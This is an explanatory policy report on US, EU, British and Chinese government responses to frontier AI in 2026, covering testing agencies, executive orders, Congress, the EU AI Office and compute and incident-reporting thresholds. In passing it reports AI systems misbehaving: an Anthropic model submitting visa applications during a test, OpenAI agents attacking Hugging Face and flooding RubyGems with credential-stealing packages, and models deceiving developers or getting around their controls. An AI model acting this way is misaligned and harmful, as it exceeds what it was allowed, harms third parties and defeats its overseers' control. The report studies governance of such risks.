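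The team kept most of its purpose through the change. It continued to test models by agreement with companies, and Republicans in Congress found it useful. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* (January 2026), the Republican chair of a House science subcommittee praised the team's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek and called the team a "crucial hub for technical AI expertise within the government".

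Other agencies began to want the job in spring 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview brought pre-release testing back into favour. CAISI announced its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said in the same statement that Lutnick had made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The statement soon disappeared from the government's website. Zvi reproduces the text in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* and quotes a Washington Post reporter who attributed the removal to sensitivities in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

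According to the Post, that office had a rival plan for a large new centre to evaluate models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Commerce officials opposed the idea, and one person described the dispute as a "knife fight".

Both sides had a reasonable case. Intelligence agencies employ professional hackers, so they can judge a model's hacking ability better than a measurement agency can. Their staff already have security clearances, and their budgets are far larger than CAISI's $15 million. But the policy analyst Neil Chilson pointed out that security agencies had opposed strong encryption and pressed for back doors into private systems. They also have a reason to keep quiet about software flaws they could exploit. Zvi thought Commerce cared too much about matters such as the business models of regional banks, but worried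 that the intelligence agencies would use their position to gain leverage over rivals.

Executive Order 14409 settled much of the dispute in June, mostly in favour of the security agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the design of the tests and the voluntary scheme. They have to consult Commerce, through NIST, but the order does not name CAISI.

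Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the order was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May, so officials had probably agreed on these roles by then. Industry had more success with the timetable. Earlier drafts asked developers for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the final version asked for 30.

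Three days after the order, Trump sent 15 senior officials a memorandum on AI in national security. The commerce secretary was not on the address list (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). This is only weak evidence that Commerce had lost influence, since other departments normally lead on national security.

As a result, the NSA decided which models mattered, while CAISI had the agreements with companies and experience testing for a wider range of risks. CAISI's agreements may also be less voluntary than they look. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement, doubted that a company with no interest in federal contracts would accept their terms, which include tests of models with some safeguards removed. If she is right, the government's influence over a developer depends on how much the developer wants to sell to it.

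### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 brought in another set of officials. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not, so the two voluntary schemes cover different companies.

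Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. (He prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has told agencies to use it.) Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. None of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department, which started the government's testing work.

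The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This gives it direct access to the only person who can overrule every department. Its legal authority is much less clear. Trump's announcement did not say what powers it would have, and nothing published by 5 October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

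The Force took its first action before its first official meeting. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and the Force responded by telling all AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but named no penalty.

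On 15 October the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would grow about 1.9-fold by then. That delay is tolerable for an advisory report, but any law or regulation that follows will take more time.

According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the Force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on risk, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The White House is thus considering loss of control over AI again, after the June order left it out. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a Bloomberg report that members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first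 meeting.

According to Stan, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, while Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. Some companies may find it hard to confide in Michael. Zvi reports that he had said earlier in the year that the Pentagon would not add Anthropic to its list of AI suppliers.

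Some members of the Force have powers in their own jobs that the group seems to lack. The FTC can take a company to court for deceiving consumers, and it has often done so when firms broke their privacy promises. Ferguson could try the same argument against a company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it. A court might not agree, and the Force's other members would have no vote on the case. The Pentagon can also decide whose models to buy.

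On 5 November, the Justice Department created a separate body, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and report to the attorney general, Todd Blanche, who said it would help the department work with Clayton. The task force is supposed to stop foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Federal prosecutors can already pursue such cases because hacking and fraud are crimes, and the June order had told the attorney general to prioritise them. But prosecutors mostly deal with people who misuse or steal AI, and the task force's stated mission doesn't cover a developer that loses control of its own model.

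On 3 December members of the Super Intelligence Force met representatives of the six companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not get into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

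These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. Outsiders can see in January whether each company has named an auditor. They will learn less about the quality of the audits, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord sets no fine for missing a date, though a company that misses one faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

| Body or agreement | Authority | Budget |
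|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in Commerce | Tests models by agreement; cannot require access or block a release | About $15 million for operations |
| NSA, under the June order | Decides which models are "covered"; developers join the scheme by choice | No new money from the order |
| White House accord | None in law | None; companies pay for their own controls and audits |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and reports to the president; no known power to punish a company | None known |
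| Justice Department task force | Existing power to investigate and prosecute crimes | None known beyond the department's own |

The Force has the most influence over the president but the least legal authority, while CAISI has the most experience of testing models in general but a very small budget. Together they could give the administration a fairly effective system, if CAISI tested models for the Force and the Force took bad results to Trump. But this depends on personal cooperation between departments that were fighting in May, and the Force could lose its influence if Clayton left.

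### Why Congress is slow on subjects that belong to many committees

Unlike the president, Congress can fund a testing body for years, write it into statute so that a new president cannot simply close it, and pass a law that compels companies to submit to tests. Nearly all of this work starts in committees, each with jurisdiction over particular subjects.

1. A member introduces the bill. In the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee whose subjects it touches and usually names one as the primary committee. The Senate normally refers a bill only to the committee responsible for most of its content.
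2. The chair of each committee decides whether to hold hearings and a vote. Most bills go no further than this. The Speaker can give the secondary committees a deadline, but leaders dislike making enemies of their own chairs.
3. Committees that share a bill negotiate over its text. A chair who agrees to let it through without a vote often asks for a letter confirming that the committee keeps its claim to the subject.
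4. Party leaders in each chamber decide whether to bring the bill to the floor. In the Senate, it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes to end debate.
5. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president can veto it. A bill that has not finished when the two-year Congress ends is dead, and its sponsor has to start again.

A bill that required tests of frontier models, tightened chip export controls, made developers liable for damage and gave CAISI a larger budget could involve seven House committees. The tests would concern the science committee, which oversees NIST, and the Energy and Commerce Committee, which covers much of business regulation. Liability belongs to the Judiciary Committee, export controls to Foreign Affairs and funding to Appropriations. The intelligence and armed services committees could also claim jurisdiction if the NSA took part. The Senate divides the work differently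 and gives export controls to its Banking Committee.

A bill that needs approval from several committees can fail even if each one is likely to approve it. If five committees each have an 80% chance of approving the bill before the Congress ends, and those chances are independent, it has only a 33% chance of getting through all five. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a strong Speaker can press all the chairs at once, while a dispute between two chairs may hold up the rest.

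Members have good reasons to defend their committee's jurisdiction. It determines which laws a chair can write, which company heads have to answer the committee's questions and which industries take an interest in its members' election campaigns. Chairs also have reason to hold on to AI in particular, because it may become one of the most important subjects in Congress.

In *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) interviewed members of Congress, their staff and technology executives, and analysed 150 AI-related bills from the 2023–2024 Congress. They saw growing agreement between legislators and industry, but described the legislative environment as fragmented. Bills also fail because members disagree about the content, so interviews and bill counts can't show how much of the delay comes from committee boundaries.

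Even within a single committee, discussion of AI tends to spread across many topics. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", according to an account published by Rep. Min's office, one member asked about pornographic images that use a person's likeness, another worried that a model might refuse to help the military kill, and a third raised the war with Iran, energy use and the climate. These are all proper subjects for Congress, but they would leave an expert little time to explain how quickly models are improving.

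### The stall of September 2026

Congress returned from its summer break on 14 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down. The House had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Several bills already existed, including one that would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Senators from both parties were working on compulsory tests and reports of catastrophic dangers but had not published a text.

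The parties disagreed internally as well as with each other. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race with China. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted one. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause the development of advanced systems, while some Democrats preferred tougher safety reviews. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a classified briefing for all senators.

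On 29 September, while Trump was having lunch with the company heads, Senator Mark Warner tried to bypass the committees by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. He said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress did not need to act.

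Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, and the bill did not advance. Roll Call reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state laws, and said Congress should not legislate hastily. He was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

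Committee jurisdiction explains only part of this. Any senator can block a bill brought up by unanimous consent, so Cruz did not need to be a committee chair to stop this one. He also had substantive objections, and a bill that had no number and that members had barely read could fairly be called rushed. Jurisdiction mattered more for what Warner could do next, because his bill dealt with a board in the Commerce Department and would normally go through the committee that Cruz chaired.

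The short congressional calendar made matters worse. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, said the Senate should return before the election only if AI caused a catastrophe, and should otherwise take up the subject after it. That was realistic given senators' October schedules, but it meant the strongest warnings so far had arrived when Congress was least able to respond.

### The election and the argument over a new committee

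The election on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December they had won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two issues, so it is unclear how many of these voters wanted safety rules and how many objected to a data centre near their home.

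The new Democratic majorities make hearings much easier to hold but laws only a little easier to pass. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, notes that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override a Trump veto. Wiblin, who wants Congress to slow the AI race, thinks it lacks the votes to do so over a veto.

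He suggests working around the veto instead. Senators could question nominees for AI posts, and committees could make company staff testify under oath. Congress could also put money for CAISI into a bill the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Members of both parties were already trying this route with chip export rules, and both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding some of them. This is easier when the parties agree on the subject, and chip sales to China were a bigger scandal that month than AI safety.

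Some members from both parties acted before January by launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members in the House by the end of November. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. When an AI system fails or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise Congress. That could save days. But a caucus is an informal group with no budget of its own, and it can't force a witness to appear or send a bill to the floor.

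A new committee could do more, depending on how Congress designed it. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time, while a joint committee has members from both chambers. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Some future committee chairs were campaigning against one because they did not want to lose control of the subject, according to a November Semafor report described by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee but lost the contest for Democratic leader to Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the idea.

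The chairs' case deserves consideration even though it serves their own interests. Existing committees have staff, the power to write laws and years of experience with the industries that use AI. They could begin work in the first week of January, whereas a new committee would first need members, rooms and a budget. Many of AI's effects are also specific to a field, so a committee that understands medicines is better placed to write rules on AI in hospitals than one that understands language models. A bipartisan House task force took this view in December 2024, when it endorsed a "sectoral regulatory structure" and an incremental approach (CRA, *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*, 2024).

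That argument works well for the uses of AI but less well for the most capable models themselves. The same model can help a hospital, a bank and a hacker, and it has to be tested for dangerous abilities before anyone knows which of them will use it. No committee has overseeing these models as its main job. A new one could hire a few technical staff to follow AI progress from month to month, and its members would not have to relearn the basics at every hearing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues for such a committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) because it considers the danger of AI systems that automate AI research serious and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively.

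Whether the new committee could write laws would matter more than its name. Two existing congressional committees have held hearings on AI but can't send a bill to the floor, so they have to persuade another committee to take up their ideas. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Miller, 2024) describes the Joint Economic Committee's June 2024 hearing, which covered topics from healthcare paperwork to training language models on government science data. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard from Jack Clark a year later.

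Two earlier House select committees show the difference that power over legislation makes. In 2007 the House created one on energy independence and global warming but gave it no such power, partly because the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee objected to losing jurisdiction. The select committee held many hearings, but the main climate bill went through Energy and Commerce, and Republicans closed the select committee after they won the House. In June 2002 the House set up a select committee to assemble the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. The standing committees sent it their recommendations by a fixed date, it combined them, and the House passed the bill in July.

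The second model removes much of the chairs' objection, because they can still contribute and lose only the ability to delay. But it worked under unusual pressure, less than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and with a president who wanted the law. If Democrats copied it in 2027, they could get a bill through the House quickly, but the Senate could still block it or Trump could veto it. If Jeffries can't get a select committee with legislative power, he would probably do better to give existing committees a joint deadline than to create another body that can only hold hearings.

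### The European Union

The EU was able to legislate on general-purpose models soon after ChatGPT because it already had a bill it could amend. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and contained little about models that can do many things. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments, which pass EU laws, could add rules for these models while they were considering the bill. A new proposal would have needed new consultations and an assessment of its effects.

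The idea of covering general-purpose AI predated ChatGPT. The Council adopted its position six days after OpenAI released the product, too soon to be a reaction, and its text already contained a short section on general-purpose AI that left most of the details for later. Parliament, which had not yet taken a position, wrote specific duties for "foundation models" over the following months and approved them in June 2023. ChatGPT's release therefore strengthened provisions that some governments already wanted and gave Parliament a reason to insist on them.

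The EU's weak central authority nearly kept binding rules for foundation models out of the AI Act. In November 2023, when France and Germany both had promising AI companies, they and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. No EU leader can overrule a large member state the way a prime minister can overrule a department. Parliament and the governments reached a compromise that December, with stricter duties for only the most powerful models, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

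The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 to supervise general-purpose models. The developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the office has been able to act for the Commission in several ways:

- It can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand technical access, including to source code.
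- It can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.
- The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are much stronger than those of CAISI or the British institute, but they came 44 months after ChatGPT. If the compute behind a frontier model grew fivefold a year, it would have risen about 365-fold in that time. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

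Hiring may limit what the office can do with its powers. In 2025 the Commission said it had more than 125 staff, but this included lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so fewer could test a frontier model. EU bodies normally hire only EU citizens, on fixed pay scales that can't compete with AI companies' pay. But the office is unusually well protected from elections. European voters chose a new Parliament in June 2024, and the Act took effect that summer as planned. A future Commission could enforce the Act gently, but it would need Parliament and the Council to pass a new law to remove the office's powers.

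### China

China's leaders gave AI formal attention early. The Politburo, the 24 or so people at the top of the Communist Party, holds regular study sessions at which an expert lectures on a subject and the party leader then sets out his views. It held one on AI in October 2018, more than a year before OpenAI's researchers published the scaling laws, and another on 25 April 2025.

Xinhua, the official news agency, published a summary of the 2025 session. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, especially in advanced chips and basic software, and for the state to pool the whole country's resources. He also said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He wanted faster work on laws and ethical rules, and systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

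The session shows that AI mattered to the leadership, because the Politburo holds only a limited number of these meetings each year. Ministries, provinces and universities also treat the published summary as an instruction and adjust their plans. The summary gives much less evidence of what the leaders believe, because Xinhua does not publish the lecture or the discussion. Outsiders can't tell whether Zheng showed the Politburo a capability trend, whether anyone disagreed or which risks Xi had in mind. Most of the published remarks were about development, and a smaller part near the end was about safety.

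The actions of Chinese agencies are easier to observe. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The agency could move this fast because it already had broad legal powers over online services and did not need a vote in a legislature. The rules dealt mainly with what chatbots tell the public, an old concern of this regulator, so their speed doesn't show that the agency was responding early to scaling.

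China's strong central government has not decided everything quickly. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law for drafting in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but its 2025 plan listed no draft. Several ministries share responsibility for AI, and some of them exist to promote industry. They may have disagreed about the law, or the leaders may have decided that it would slow Chinese companies down. Either explanation fits the public record. Western ministers may be told that Beijing is ignoring AI risk or that it is quietly ahead on safety, but the record does not establish either claim.

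### The five factors compared

Which government responds first depends on what counts as a response. China was the first to have binding rules on chatbots. Britain had the first strong testing team, because its prime minister wanted one and it was free to recruit researchers. The EU was slower than both but gained the widest legal powers over frontier models. When a model alarmed US security agencies, the executive branch reacted within a month, using voluntary agreements. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by early December 2026.

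No single factor explains the order in which governments responded. Existing legal authority comes closest. It helps to explain China's speed in 2023 and the American chip controls of 2022, and the EU had something similar in a half-finished bill. Centralised power speeds up a decision only if the leader wants one. Trump set up a Force within days but refused compulsory tests for months. The ratings below are judgments based on these few cases.

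| | Power at the centre | Legal authority in hand | Hiring specialists | Rivalry over responsibility | Survival after an election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British government | Strong while the prime minister is secure | Weak over frontier models | Good; more than 100 technical staff | Moderate; grew with the 2026 reorganisation | Fairly good so far, but no law protects the institute |
| US executive | Strong | Strong on exports and crime, weak on testing | Limited by CAISI's small budget | High between Commerce and the security agencies | Weak; a new president can reverse orders |
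| US Congress | Weak; chairs can delay their leaders | Can write any law, but needs 60 senators and usually the president | Poor; few technical staff | High between committees | Laws last, but unfinished bills die every two years |
| European Union | Weak; large member states can hold up a bill | Strong since August 2026 | Limited by pay and citizenship rules | Moderate | Strong; only a new law can remove the powers |
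| China | Very strong | Strong over online services | Hard to judge from outside | Present between ministries, but mostly hidden | No competitive elections; depends on the leadership |

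## Writing rules that keep up with a trend

Governments have responded fastest to AI when officials already had the legal power they needed. Legislators find it difficult to provide that power in advance because a bill takes months or years to pass and must set the threshold at which duties begin for models that nobody has built yet. If the threshold is too low, the law covers ordinary products and regulators waste time on paperwork. If it is too high, or depends on the wrong measurement, a dangerous model can appear without any duty applying to it.

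### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that brings a legal duty into force. Laws and bills on advanced AI use four kinds.

| Trigger | When it applies | How officials can check it | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, once the developer has planned the run | Fairly easily, from the chips used or the size of the model and its data | Train just below the threshold, or improve the model in other ways |
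| Tested capability | Late in training or afterwards | With difficulty; testers need skill and access | Test badly, or stop before finding the ability |
| Company size | Before the company has built anything | Easily, from audited accounts | Split the company, or put off earning revenue |
| Reported incident | After something has gone wrong | Only if the developer notices and reports it | Avoid looking, or read the definition narrowly |

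Tested capability is closest to what governments worry about, but it is the hardest to write into law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 and points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. A duty that depends on either can't bind anyone until there is an agreed test for it. Company size is easy to check, but it can't be used to judge a particular model, and a small company may build a dangerous one.

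*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) sets out why training compute became the usual basis for rules. The chips for a large training run are scarce, so officials can track who has them. Scaling laws give a rough idea of what a run will produce, which lets a regulator prepare before the model exists. Only a few rich companies can afford the largest runs, so rules based on compute mostly leave small firms and ordinary users alone.

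### The thresholds governments chose

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The order also covered very large data centres. Biden's staff meant these thresholds to apply only until the commerce secretary set better ones, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

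The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has limited staff and needs a definite cutoff to decide which models to examine.

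California's SB 53 returned to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York adopted similar definitions in the final version of its RAISE Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related laws on frontier safety. It explains a federal bill meant to replace all three.

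| Law | Compute threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The tenfold gap between Brussels and California looks large, but at recent growth rates it amounts to about 17 months of progress.

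### How a fixed threshold ages

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year from there, the compute after t years is

C(t) = 2 × 10²⁵ × 5^t

| Date | Largest run on this trend | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times | 0.2 times |
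| March 2024 | 10²⁶ | 10 times | Equal |
| March 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times | 5 times |
| March 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 250 times | 25 times |

GPT-4 was already above the European threshold when legislators agreed on it in December 2023. The American threshold was five times GPT-4's compute, which gave only a year's warning.

The formula worked well for two years. It gives about 4.4 × 10²⁶ for February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, and Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 4.6 × 10²⁶. Grok-3 came out four weeks after Trump revoked the order, so the federal reporting duty ended just as models of the size it covered were being released to the public.

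The formula has been less accurate since then. For November 2026 it gives about 7 × 10²⁷, roughly 15 times the largest run that Epoch AI knew of that month. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed, or developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their size. A regulator with a legal right to the figures could find out which explanation is correct.

Smaller developers eventually cross a fixed threshold too. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a company whose runs are always a tenth the size of the leader's will cross it about 17 months later (log 10 / log 5 years), and one whose runs are a hundredth the size will cross it after 34 months. GPT-4 was probably the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested about that many models in total by July 2026.

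A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when larger models exist. Legislators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run, for example by covering every run at least a tenth its size. The number of covered models would then stay steadier, and the regulator's workload would be easier to plan. But one company could exempt its competitors from the law by training a much larger model. A relative threshold therefore suits a testing body with few staff better than it suits a law against particular dangers.

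### Why compute can mislead

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two, and soon afterwards a company could match it with a model below the European threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing list of ordinary models while missing smaller ones with abilities that used to need a huge training run.

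The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided an early example. It says the model underlying its R1 system uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet with R1, DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's advance in reasoning models within a few months, as Caputo notes.

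A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses more computing power but doesn't add to the training total. Even within one company, a model trained with more compute can be less capable. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have given more attention to GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

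Caputo wrote early in 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. He thought pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, might be reaching a limit because good text was running out. He cited an estimate that the world has 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models were trained on about 15 trillion. Training data could therefore grow 20-fold. If model size grows in step with text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, compute could grow about 400-fold, which would take 3.7 years at a rate of fivefold a year. On these figures the limit was real but still a few years away, though usable text might run out sooner because much of the total is of poor quality.

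His proposals for adapting the rules differ a lot in how practical they are:

- Officials could follow methods instead of companies. There are fewer ways of improving models than there are firms using them, so a regulator that understood the newest training methods could watch for breakthroughs without inspecting every developer.
- Training on sensitive data, such as certain biological research, could bring extra tests. A trusted body could also hold the most dangerous data and admit only vetted researchers.
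- Laws could count all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would report customers whose use of a model passed a set amount.
- Governments could restrict the spread of new algorithms. Caputo rejects this as a main strategy because ideas leak quickly and such controls would invite abuse.
- Regulators could build up their own staff and offer free, partly automated evaluations, perhaps with a safety accreditation that helps a company attract customers or get cheaper insurance.

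Counting compute during use closes an obvious gap, but it is intrusive. Heavy use is usually innocent, so a regulator would have to learn what customers were doing to spot a dangerous project. Sensitive data is a better additional trigger for biology than for hacking, because harmful knowledge in biology is fairly specific, while people learn both attack and defence in hacking from the same public code. The last proposal helps whichever training method prevails, but it requires the most staff, who are scarce.

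Compute is still useful because a developer knows how much it plans to use before it has a model to test, and using a lot more is still a fairly reliable way to get a more capable model. It therefore works well as a first filter. Regulators can use it to decide which developers must submit to tests, then use the results to decide what else those developers must do. A harmless model caught by the filter only goes through an unnecessary test, but the rules need another trigger for dangerous models that the filter misses.

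Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, published with Amodei's essay, is a filter of this kind. It applies to models above 10²⁵ operations from companies that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It would cover Anthropic and its main competitors, but not a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

### When an incident is the trigger

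Incident reports do not depend on a forecast of which models will be dangerous, so they can catch what a compute threshold misses. But someone still has to define an incident, and these definitions have also become outdated.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, traces the Act's definition of a reportable incident. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI's agents did no physical damage when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a literal reading would not have required a report.

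OpenAI reported that attack to the AI Office anyway. It did not report a May attack in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

California's definition is narrower. A developer has to report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so a foreign government could steal a frontier model without the developer having to report it. A developer has to report a model that deceives it only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks no developer can judge with confidence.

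SB 53's incident rule has the same weakness as its compute threshold, because it also covers only models above 10²⁶ operations. It is not publicly known whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was above that threshold. LawAI would base the reporting duty on the developer instead, so that it covered all of a frontier company's general-purpose models, including unreleased ones. It would also list events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and require a report whether or not harm followed. These changes would produce many more reports, and officials would need staff to read them. The extra work is reasonable, since reports are meant to help officials learn about a danger while it is still small.

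Even a good list takes time to write. In 2022 the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

### Two bills before Congress

Two federal bills from 2026 show how much the choice of trigger depends on the duty attached to it.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Counting this later training addresses one of Caputo's complaints, but it doesn't cover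 the computing power used when people run the model.

Duties then grow with the size of the company, measured over three years:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly outside audit |
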